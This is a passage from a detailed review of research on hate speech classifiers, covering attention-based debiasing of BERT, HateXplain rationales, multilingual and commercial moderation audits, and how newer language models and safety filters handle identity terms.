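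The penalty's small size is another reason for doubt. As explained earlier, the written formula confines the entropy in a ten-token comment to between 2.23 and 2.30. Moving all twelve layers from one extreme to the other would lower the loss by only about 0.009 (0.01 × 12 × 0.073), whereas the classification loss for the misjudged example "As a Muslim woman, I agree" was 1.17. A penalty this small could still matter late in training, when the classification loss on most training comments is close to zero. But Attanasio and colleagues do not report how far EAR raised the entropy or whether it reduced BERT's reliance on identity terms.

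Chance may also have contributed. If the reported spread of 13% over ten runs for EAR means 13 points of BPSN AUC, the standard error is about 4 points. The gain of 8.6 points on the English templates would then be only about twice the standard error, which doesn't include the variation in plain BERT's own results.

### Widening or narrowing attention after training

Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Attend More or Less?*, avoided the problem of different training by changing the weights of finished classifiers. They multiplied the numbers inside every head's softmax by a constant β:

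attention weights = softmax(β × qK / √d)

A β below 1 makes the attention weights more even, and a β above 1 shifts attention toward the token with the largest weight. The table shows the effect on the toy head described earlier, in which CLS attends to four tokens.

| Token | Weight with β = 0.5 | Original weight (β = 1) | Weight with β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| muslim | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
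| agree | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| SEP | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.96 |

In this head, spreading the attention *increases* the weight on "muslim", because the extra weight comes from SEP. Many of BERT's heads put most of their weight on special tokens, so EAR may have the same effect in them. Higher entropy reduces the weight on an identity term only where that term had an unusually large share.

Zayed and colleagues measured fairness by swapping the gender words in template sentences and comparing how often the classifier flagged the two versions. Their measure, demographic parity, is 1 minus the difference between the two rates. For each model and dataset, they chose the β with the highest validation parity among those that lowered validation AUC by less than 3%.

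BERT did best with wider attention on all three datasets (β between 0.3 and 0.5), while RoBERTa did best with much narrower attention on two of them (β of 4 and 9). Training BERT with EAR, which also widens attention, lowered parity by 3.3% on a Twitter dataset and 1.5% on Wikipedia comments. Both falls are more than twice their standard error over five runs. Two ways of widening BERT's attention therefore had opposite effects on parity, so attention width alone cannot determine how fairly a classifier treats a term.

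Demographic parity is a poor measure of false positives, however. A classifier that flagged every sentence, or none, would have perfect parity. Parity also rose as β approached 0, when every token attends equally to all others and the classifier becomes less accurate. These results help show whether a classifier treats men and women alike, but provide little evidence of whether it flags harmless comments that mention either.

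### Human highlights as a target for attention

Researchers can also train attention towards particular words instead of widening it everywhere. Mathew and colleagues built HateXplain for this purpose. They used lists of words to collect 9,055 posts from Twitter and 11,093 from Gab, and paid online workers to label them. Three people judged whether each post was hateful, offensive or normal, and which communities it targeted. For hateful and offensive posts, two or three people also highlighted the rationale, meaning the words that justified the label. They highlighted about 5.5 tokens per post, and the average post was 23 tokens long.

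Mathew and colleagues turn the highlights into a target by averaging them over the annotators and applying softmax. Suppose that all three annotators highlight "hate" in "I hate all Muslims" and two highlight "Muslims". The averages for the four words are 0, 1, 0 and 0.67. Before the softmax, the averages are divided by a "temperature", which controls how strongly the target weights are concentrated on the highlighted words. With a temperature of 0.25, the target weights are 0.01, 0.77, 0.01 and 0.20. A normal post has no highlights, so every token gets the same target weight, which is 0.11 for each of the nine tokens of "As a Muslim woman, I agree".

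The training loss adds a penalty for the mismatch between this target and the CLS token's attention weights in BERT's last layer. Mathew and colleagues multiplied the penalty by 100, the value that gave the best classification results.

On real test posts, BPSN AUC rose from 0.709 to 0.745, subgroup AUC from 0.762 to 0.807, and BNSP AUC only from 0.757 to 0.763. These posts lack the symmetry of templates, so the larger gain in BPSN AUC than in BNSP AUC suggests that the model handles harmless posts that mention a community better. This is the most favourable result for the idea that training attention weights reduces false positives, but the published scores have no error margins.

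Closer agreement with human highlights can't explain the gain, because agreement fell slightly, from an F1 score of 0.130 to 0.120. Mathew and colleagues took the five tokens with the largest attention weights and divided the number they shared with the human highlights by the number of distinct tokens in the two sets combined. If the model and the annotators each pick five tokens and share four, the result is 4/6, or 0.67. Anything above 0.5 counted as a match, and the F1 score was calculated from these matches. In a recurrent network with a single attention layer, the F1 score rose from 0.167 to 0.222, but BPSN AUC fell from 0.662 to 0.636.

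The attention target may also have helped BERT by revealing the label, since it is uneven for every toxic post and perfectly even for every normal one. The extra penalty could therefore give BERT additional training in telling toxic posts from normal ones, regardless of which words the annotators highlighted.

### A head that learned to copy the highlights

Eilertsen and colleagues achieved a much closer match with a method they call Supervised Rational Attention. They trained the weights that CLS gives in a single head, in the ninth of BERT's twelve layers, with this loss:

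L = L′ + α × (1/n) × the sum of (aᵢ − rᵢ)² over all n tokens

Here aᵢ is the attention weight on token i, and rᵢ is 1 if at least half of the annotators who gave highlights marked the token and 0 otherwise. α was 10 in the main experiment. The second term applies only to hateful or offensive posts with highlights.

The attention weights add up to 1, so they cannot equal 1 on several tokens at once, and the penalty is lowest when the head divides its weight equally among the highlighted tokens. If annotators highlight "hate" and "Muslims" in "I hate all Muslims", the penalty is lowest with a weight of 0.5 on each. The method therefore trains the head to put more weight on identity terms whenever annotators highlight them.

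The table gives the results on HateXplain. Eilertsen and colleagues copied the first column of scores from Mathew and colleagues, but split the posts into training and test sets themselves. In a supplementary experiment, they also trained BERT on their own split with α = 0, which is a fairer baseline.

| Measure | Plain BERT, borrowed scores | Plain BERT, own division | Trained head, α = 10 | Trained head, α = 100 |
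|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with human highlights | 0.130 | 0.019 | 0.539 | 0.572 |
| BPSN AUC | 0.709 | 0.717 | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| Subgroup AUC | 0.762 | 0.717 | 0.714 | 0.716 |
| BNSP AUC | 0.757 | 0.817 | 0.835 | 0.820 |

Compared with the borrowed scores, the method seems to raise BPSN AUC slightly, lower subgroup AUC by five points and raise BNSP AUC by eight. These changes almost disappear when the method is compared with plain BERT on the same data split. A second set of runs with α = 10 gave a BPSN AUC of 0.721 and a BNSP AUC of 0.819, so the remaining differences are about as large as those between two sets of runs. Eilertsen and colleagues present the subgroup result as a loss of fairness and the BNSP result as an improvement, but the comparison with their own baseline doesn't support either claim.

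### Why did the errors stay the same?

Human annotators often highlight the words that cause false positives. The most frequently highlighted words in HateXplain include "white", "moslems" and several slurs. This helps explain why the training did not draw attention away from identity terms, but it can't explain why the predictions hardly changed. If the predictions depended on this attention head, more weight on identity terms should have produced more false positives.

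One of Eilertsen and colleagues' examples supports the same conclusion. In a friendly post that used a reclaimed racial slur, the trained head gave 99% of its weight to the two pieces of that word, and the classifier still correctly labelled the post as normal. Although this is a single example, it shows that concentrating attention on an identity term is not sufficient to cause a false positive.

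The loss also excludes normal posts, so it doesn't train the head on harmless mentions of a group. This explanation fits the contrast with Mathew and colleagues, whose target covers normal posts and whose BPSN AUC rose. But their method also used a different layer, penalty and division of the data. A proper test would add a target for normal posts to Eilertsen and colleagues' loss and keep everything else the same.

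The best-supported explanation is that information can reach BERT's output by too many other routes. The method trains only one of 144 heads, and three more layers follow it. The correlation between the head's weights and the human highlights rose from −0.08 to 0.65, while accuracy changed by less than two points. Accuracy would very likely have changed more if the classifier's predictions depended strongly on those weights. Eilertsen and colleagues got similar accuracy and a similar match to the highlights when they trained any other head in the same layer, or the average of all twelve heads in any of six layers. They do not report BPSN AUC for these variants, so we can't tell whether training a whole layer would have reduced false positives.

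Faulty labels might hide a small improvement. Eilertsen and colleagues found 597 apparent model errors among 1,922 test posts, and two researchers judged 335 of those posts to have problematic labels. Removing the 335 posts raised accuracy from 0.696 to 0.814. But the researchers reviewed only posts where the trained model disagreed with the label, so removing any of them was bound to raise that model's accuracy. The same clean-up might have helped plain BERT just as much.

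### Do the trained weights show what the model uses?

If training made BERT base its predictions on the highlighted words, deleting the tokens with the largest attention weights should change the prediction more than before (higher comprehensiveness), and keeping only those tokens should change it less (a lower rationale sufficiency score).

| Classifier | How the tokens were chosen | Comprehensiveness | Rationale sufficiency score |
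|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | attention weights | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| Plain BERT | LIME | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| BERT trained by Mathew and colleagues | attention weights | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT trained by Mathew and colleagues | LIME | 0.500 | 0.004 |
| BERT trained by Eilertsen and colleagues | attention weights | 0.417 | −0.013 |

After Mathew and colleagues' training, the attention weights became worse, on both measures, at identifying the words that determined the classification. LIME did better on both.

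The weights trained by Eilertsen and colleagues did better on sufficiency. The classifier became very slightly more confident when only the highlighted tokens were left. Those tokens were therefore enough for the verdict, which is unsurprising when they are slurs and insults, but the classifier may still have used the rest of the post. There is no sign in the comprehensiveness score that it relied on the highlighted tokens more than plain BERT relied on its own top tokens, though this comparison is rough because the two were tested on different posts.

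### Learning from highlights without fixing the weights

Kim, Lee and Sohn (2022), in *Why Is It Hate Speech?*, used the same highlights without constraining the attention weights. In their method, masked rationale prediction, BERT first received a post together with a vector for each token that indicated whether annotators had highlighted it. They blanked out some of these vectors, and BERT learned to predict the missing ones from the words and the remaining vectors. In a normal post, the right answer for every token was "not highlighted". The researchers then removed the highlights and trained BERT as an ordinary classifier.

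BPSN AUC on the original HateXplain split rose from 0.709 to 0.748 when BERT was first trained to predict which words annotators had highlighted. In a control, BERT spent the first stage predicting hidden words in the same posts instead. That version reached only 0.677, so extra training on the posts does not explain the gain. But predicting highlights also teaches BERT which posts are toxic, since only toxic posts have any. A fairer control would have used the toxicity labels in the first stage without the highlights.

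*Bi-Attention HateXplain* (Tchuente Mondjo, 2026) changes how a recurrent network computes attention. In the earlier network, neighbouring words could receive sharply different weights even where the human target weights were uniform. The new network adds a second recurrent layer that reads the post in both directions before assigning weights. BPSN AUC rose from 0.636 to 0.724, but accuracy also rose and the extra layer made the network larger, so the gain may not come from the change in attention alone.

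Across these studies, a closer match between attention and human highlights did not go with a higher BPSN AUC.

| Study | Model | Match with highlights | BPSN AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathew and colleagues | BERT | 0.130 → 0.120 | 0.709 → 0.745 |
| Mathew and colleagues | recurrent network | 0.167 → 0.222 | 0.662 → 0.636 |
| Kim, Lee and Sohn | BERT | 0.130 → 0.141 | 0.709 → 0.748 |
| Eilertsen and colleagues, own baseline, α = 100 | BERT | 0.019 → 0.572 | 0.717 → 0.719 |
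| Tchuente Mondjo | recurrent network | 0.222 → 0.230 | 0.636 → 0.724 |

The three large gains in BPSN AUC came with almost no change in how closely the attention weights matched human reasons, and BPSN AUC barely changed when that match changed most. The highlights or the extra training may well reduce false positives, but apparently not by making the attention weights resemble human reasons.

### Does it matter which words people highlight?

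Annotators often disagree about which words justify a label. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an agreement of 0.49 for the HateXplain highlights, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one post about immigration, all three annotators highlighted "islamic", but only one highlighted "refugees" and "idiot". Training attention to match the majority's highlights would direct it to "islamic" and away from "idiot".

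Muscato and colleagues retrained the earlier methods with other attention targets, such as every word that any annotator had highlighted, or words sampled at random. For Supervised Rational Attention on HateXplain, the random target gave a match with human highlights of 0.557, compared with 0.539 for the original, while accuracy fell from 0.696 to 0.659. It is hard to see how a head could learn to match human highlights from words drawn at random from the whole post, so they may have sampled only from highlighted words, but their description is unclear. They also trained each version only once and averaged the attention of all tokens instead of using only CLS attention, so the two match scores are not strictly comparable. On Portuguese comments, the random target gave a far worse match than the original, 0.373 against 0.716.

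The other studies lack a control that trains attention toward random words. If BPSN AUC rose as much with random words as with human highlights, the benefit would come from the extra training signal and not from the words people highlighted. Muscato and colleagues could have tested this, but they measured only classification and explanation quality, not bias.

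## Does the pattern appear in other models, languages and commercial systems?

Classifiers other than plain BERT also rely on identity terms and wrongly flag harmless mentions of groups, but some newer systems make far fewer of these errors. In a 2024 audit, five commercial moderation services flagged between 1% and 77% of harmless texts, depending on the service and the dataset. Four language models tested in September 2026 flagged fewer than 10% of the harmless sentences in HateCheck, but two of them missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups.

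### A classifier that also reads grammar

In *Syntax and prejudice*, Mastromattei, Ranaldi and colleagues (2022) tried to make a classifier rely on grammar as well as words. They expected grammar to be neutral between social groups. Their model, KERM-HATE, combines BERT with a network that processes a sentence's parse tree, a diagram of its grammatical structure.

KERM-HATE was more accurate than BERT on all three standard datasets, averaged over ten training runs. It reached 80% against BERT's 67% on the Davidson tweets, 91% against 73% on the Waseem tweets, and 64% against 54% on the Founta tweets. However, about 77% of the Davidson tweets are labelled "offensive", so a program that gave every tweet that label would also beat this BERT classifier on that dataset.

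The researchers then took classifiers trained on the Davidson tweets and tested them on new topics. They collected 3,308 posts about *Black Is King*, a 2020 film with themes similar to those of the Black Lives Matter protests, and 82,801 tweets about that year's American presidential election. Ten people labelled 34 of these texts as hate speech, offensive or neither. KERM-HATE matched the majority label on 41% of them and BERT on 11%, while random guessing would match about a third. However, the annotators hardly agreed with one another (their agreement score was 0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

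Four other people looked at 25 texts with KERM-HATE's labels and parse trees coloured to show the most active parts. On average, they judged that bias had produced 55% of the labels, but their judgments of the explanations don't measure how much the model relied on identity words. Swapping one word gives more direct evidence, though only for one sentence. KERM-HATE labelled "Max is an African boy" offensive but "Max is an American boy" neither offensive nor hateful.

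Mastromattei and colleagues conclude that syntax alone cannot direct a classifier's "attention" to unbiased features. They did not measure attention weights or ask people to judge BERT's labels for bias, so we can't tell whether adding syntax reduced the problem.

### Ten more languages

*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the HateCheck tests to ten languages. Native speakers wrote 36,582 short sentences, adapting the English ones instead of translating them literally, and chose seven groups suited to each language. The researchers tested XLM-T, a multilingual relative of BERT with further pretraining on tweets. They had fine-tuned it only on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets, so for the other seven languages it had to rely on what it had learned from these three.

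The table gives the share of sentences it flagged as hateful in eight of the languages. Only the sentences in the first column of results are hateful.

| Language | Open hate | Neutral mention of a group | Positive mention of a group | Negated hate | Abuse of objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian (trained) | 75% | 16% | 19% | 66% | 26% |
| Portuguese (trained) | 84% | 43% | 33% | 81% | 29% |
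| Polish | 68% | 11% | 26% | 65% | 12% |
| Mandarin | 76% | 20% | 24% | 56% | 29% |
| German | 83% | 32% | 41% | 71% | 34% |
| Dutch | 80% | 33% | 49% | 66% | 26% |
| Arabic | 83% | 56% | 52% | 82% | 46% |
| Hindi | 75% | 51% | 60% | 90% | 51% |

The classifier wrongly flagged harmless mentions of identity groups in every language tested, but the rate varied greatly. Training on a language did not guarantee a low rate, since the classifier flagged neutral mentions more often in Portuguese, which it was trained on, than in Polish or Mandarin. In Dutch and German, it flagged praise of a group more often than neutral mentions.

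The high rates in Arabic and Hindi are weaker evidence of reliance on identity terms than they seem. In these languages, the classifier also flagged about half of the abuse aimed at objects, which names no group, so it apparently flagged too much text of every kind. In Italian, by contrast, it took context into account but often wrongly, flagging two-thirds of the sentences that reject hate.

Ordinary test sets had not revealed these faults. On tweets from the same sources as its training data, the classifier beat the best results in the papers that introduced the three datasets. *HateCheckHIn* (2022), a separate set of tests for Hindi, also reports that classifiers were biased towards particular target communities.

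### Five commercial services

Some companies sell moderation services that score a website's comments for categories such as hate or insult. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five of these services with over five million queries between March and August 2024. Perspective uses multilingual models based on BERT, and Google's service uses its PaLM 2 language model. The other three companies do not disclose enough to determine how similar their models are to BERT.

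The test texts came from four datasets. ToxiGen consists mostly of machine-written statements about groups, many of them hostile without using slurs. SBIC contains posts that often imply a stereotype. The other two, Civil Comments and HateXplain, contain more openly hostile comments. Each cell gives the share of harmless texts flagged, followed by the share of toxic texts missed.

| Service | ToxiGen | SBIC | Civil Comments | HateXplain |
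|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7% / 52% | 13% / 25% | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% |
| Google Natural Language | 39% / 36% | 50% / 22% | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% |
| Microsoft Azure | 16% / 64% | 32% / 42% | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% |
| OpenAI | 6% / 33% | 9% / 53% | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% |
| Perspective | 1% / 75% | 22% / 55% | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% |

One of these figures is probably wrong. With equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts, OpenAI's reported accuracy of 70% on ToxiGen implies that it missed about 54% of the toxic ones, not 33%.

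Perspective had the lowest false positive rate on ToxiGen, but it also missed three-quarters of the toxic statements. A low false positive rate may only mean that few texts score above the threshold. The rates of 41% to 77% on HateXplain may also be unreliable, because many of that dataset's labels are doubtful.

These rates do not show which words caused the errors, so Hartmann and colleagues measured reliance on identity words in two ways. In the first, they swapped 34 words for marginalised groups with words for a dominant group, such as "gay" with "straight", in 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on HateXplain. Averaged over the services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" 0.36. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than the same sentences with "straight". But words for Latino people often scored lower than "white". OpenAI's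 service had the smallest differences. Because each swap compares one identity term with another, it can miss cases where a service relies on both.

For the second measurement, they used SHAP to find the words that contributed most to false positives. On ToxiGen, the top five for OpenAI were "gay", "kill", "chinese", "muslim" and "christians". For Google, 26 of the top 50 groups of similar words were identity terms. Two researchers then read 928 false positives, using the SHAP scores to help identify the causes. Neutral mentions of a group made up 15% to 27% of these causes for four services and 6% for Perspective. Other causes included descriptions of hateful events, harmless uses of slurs, and counter-speech. So the services did rely on identity terms, but neutral mentions explain only a minority of their false positives.

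Google's service flagged up to 99% of the harmless ToxiGen statements about Jewish or disabled people. But the service also scores topics, and the categories listed in the audit include "Religion & belief" and "Health". Hartmann and colleagues used the highest score among the categories they judged relevant to each dataset. If they included these two, the audit counted some correct topic labels as hate speech detections. Because both words are about religion, this would also explain why swapping "Muslim" with "Christian" hardly changed Google's scores, a result that puzzled the researchers.

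### Safety filters

Chatbot developers use safety filters, which are language models trained to judge whether a text is safe. In *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025), Willats, Pennington and colleagues tested one such filter, Llama Guard 3, along with OpenAI's service and Perspective, on the English HateCheck sentences in April and May 2025. They tested each system with all its harm categories and then with only its hate categories. The researchers work for Contextual AI, which was introducing a rival product.

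| System | Categories used | Harmless sentences flagged (of 1,165) | Hateful sentences missed (of 2,563) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | all | 413 (35%) | 0 |
| OpenAI | hate | 23 (2%) | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | all | 61 (5%) | 253 (10%) |
| Llama Guard 3 | hate | 31 (3%) | 494 (19%) |
| Perspective | all | 521 (45%) | 218 (9%) |
| Perspective | identity attack | 249 (21%) | 482 (19%) |

Many of the flags in the rows for all categories are correct, because those categories include abuse that is not hate speech. The rows for hate are the better test, and they show few false positives for OpenAI's service and Llama Guard 3. Even if all 31 of Llama Guard 3's false positives were neutral or positive mentions of a group, they would be only about 10% of the 315 such sentences in HateCheck.

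Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compared four safety filters with six general language models on about 200 texts from each of seven benchmarks, including ToxiGen. Half of the texts were harmless. The general models, all fairly small and with open weights, flagged between 10% (OLMo-2-7B) and 85% (Llama-3.1-8B) of the harmless texts, with an average of 33%. All four filters flagged a smaller share of the harmless texts than that average, but two of them missed many harmful texts: 35% for Llama Guard 3 and 50% for ShieldGemma. These rates combine benchmarks on many subjects, including criminal requests and everyday morality, so they are only a rough guide to how these models treat harmless identity mentions.

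A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason before it answers flagged only 17% of the harmless texts, so the false positive rate can change greatly without a change in the network's design.

In Hu's test, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both flagged a harmless ToxiGen sentence that describes coming out to one's parents as hard but freeing, although the sentence contains no identity term.

### What changes when the wording is fixed?

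Comparing false positive rates between groups can mislead if the sentences about one group are harder than those about another. Suppose a classifier flags 5% of plain mentions of any group, and half of all sentences with a reclaimed slur, which members of a group use for themselves in a friendly way. A test with 80 plain mentions of Muslims would produce 4 false positives, or 5%. A test with 80 plain mentions of gay people and 20 sentences with reclaimed slurs would produce 14, or 14%. The rates differ by nine percentage points even though the classifier treats plain mentions of both groups identically.

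HateCheck has this imbalance because it includes reclaimed slurs for only some groups. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, removed it by keeping only the 421 templates that exist for all seven groups, of which 325 are hateful and 96 harmless. For each group, they calculated:

excess error = average over all templates of [error for this group − average error for the other six groups]

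An error counts as 1 and a correct verdict as 0.

The researchers tested four language models through online services in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. They did not fine-tune the models on hate speech, but prompted each one for a label, a confidence score and a short reason. On the full test suite, the models' balanced accuracy (the average of a model's accuracy on hateful sentences and its accuracy on harmless ones) was between 0.953 and 0.966.

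GLM showed the largest apparent difference in false positives between groups. It flagged 10.4% of all harmless sentences about Black people, but no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 false positives about Black people contained reclaimed slurs. In the shared templates, the excess was only 3.6 points, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 7.8, so a small difference may remain. The errors on reclaimed slurs affect people talking about their own group, but they do not show that GLM treats a neutral mention of Black people as hateful.

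The same correction would matter for the commercial audit, because its error rates for each group come from different texts. The audit also swapped identity words while keeping the rest of the wording fixed, and differences for "gay" remained.

DeepSeek's excess false positive rate was 0.0 for both women and immigrants, but equal rates can still be high. Wang and Song do not report a separate false positive rate for neutral and positive mentions of groups, but balanced accuracy limits how high it can be. A balanced accuracy of 0.953 means that the error rates on hateful and harmless sentences add up to 9.4%, so none of the four models can have flagged more than 9.4% of the 1,165 harmless sentences, or about 110. Even if all 110 were among the 315 neutral and positive mentions, the model would have flagged 35% of those mentions. The two BERT classifiers in the original HateCheck study flagged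 between 41% and 79%.

The true rate is probably far below 35%, because many of the errors were of other kinds. All four models failed on the same 26 sentences, and 24 of these were abuse of individuals or unprotected groups. MiniMax also flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quote hate speech to oppose it (16%), compared with about 70% for the BERT classifiers.

### Missing hate against women

Holding the wording constant did not remove the differences between groups in missed hate speech. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, DeepSeek 4.4 points more often, and GLM 1.6 points more often. The difference for MiniMax was too small to distinguish from zero.

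Hy4 labelled "I have so much disdain for these women" as not hateful, explaining that it expressed "strong personal dislike", but labelled the same sentence about trans people as hateful. Wang and Song looked at 30 templates in which Hy4 missed the version about women. In 22 of them, Hy4 described the hostility as personal or as not targeting a group, but cited the group's protected status in its explanation for at least one other version. A model's explanations may not reflect how it reached its verdict, so they are better evidence of an inconsistent standard than of its cause.

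Giving the models a clearer definition of hate speech did not solve the problem. Wang and Song added HateCheck's own definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt. The excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, but both changes could be due to chance. Hy4's excess for immigrants, whom the definition does not mention, rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

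These models' verdicts therefore still depend on which group a sentence names. Among the hateful templates, swapping only the group changed Hy4's verdict in 10.5% of cases and MiniMax's in 0.9%. But the usual error is to miss a hateful sentence, rather than to flag a harmless one like "As a Muslim woman, I agree". The word "women" contributes too little to a hateful verdict, whereas identity terms in BERT classifiers often contribute too much.

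### Do public test suites flatter newer models?

HateCheck has been public for years, so its sentences and labels may be in a newer model's training data. Developers may also have used it to find and correct faults in their models. Either would improve results on HateCheck more than on new comments. Wang and Song do not report checking for this. Hy4 and DeepSeek missed some cases about women, so they had not memorised all the answers, but partial exposure could still have helped.

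The sentences are also shorter and clearer than most online comments, so a model that handles "I live with two Muslims" correctly may still flag a long, sarcastic comment about a mosque.

Results for commercial services can vary widely between tests. OpenAI's service flagged 41% of the harmless HateXplain posts in 2024 but 2% of the harmless HateCheck sentences in 2025, when Willats and colleagues used only its hate categories. The posts and labels also differed, and OpenAI may have changed the model in between. Perspective's AUC in the 2024 audit was 0.97 on Civil Comments, which its developer published, but between 0.70 and 0.83 on the other three datasets. Familiarity with Civil Comments may have helped, but Amazon's service also reached 0.97 on it, so those comments may just be easier to classify.

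Willats and colleagues ran a partly fresh test by putting three new groups into the HateCheck templates: Trump voters, furries (fans of human-like animal characters) and homeless people. The F1 score of OpenAI's hate categories fell from 0.996 to 0.923. Judging by the reported scores, nearly all the new errors were missed attacks, and at most about eight of the 318 harmless sentences were wrongly flagged. Many of the misses may reflect policy, since hate speech rules often do not protect these groups. The low false positive count is encouraging, but training data probably link these three names to hate less strongly than "Muslim" or "gay", and the template sentences were already public.
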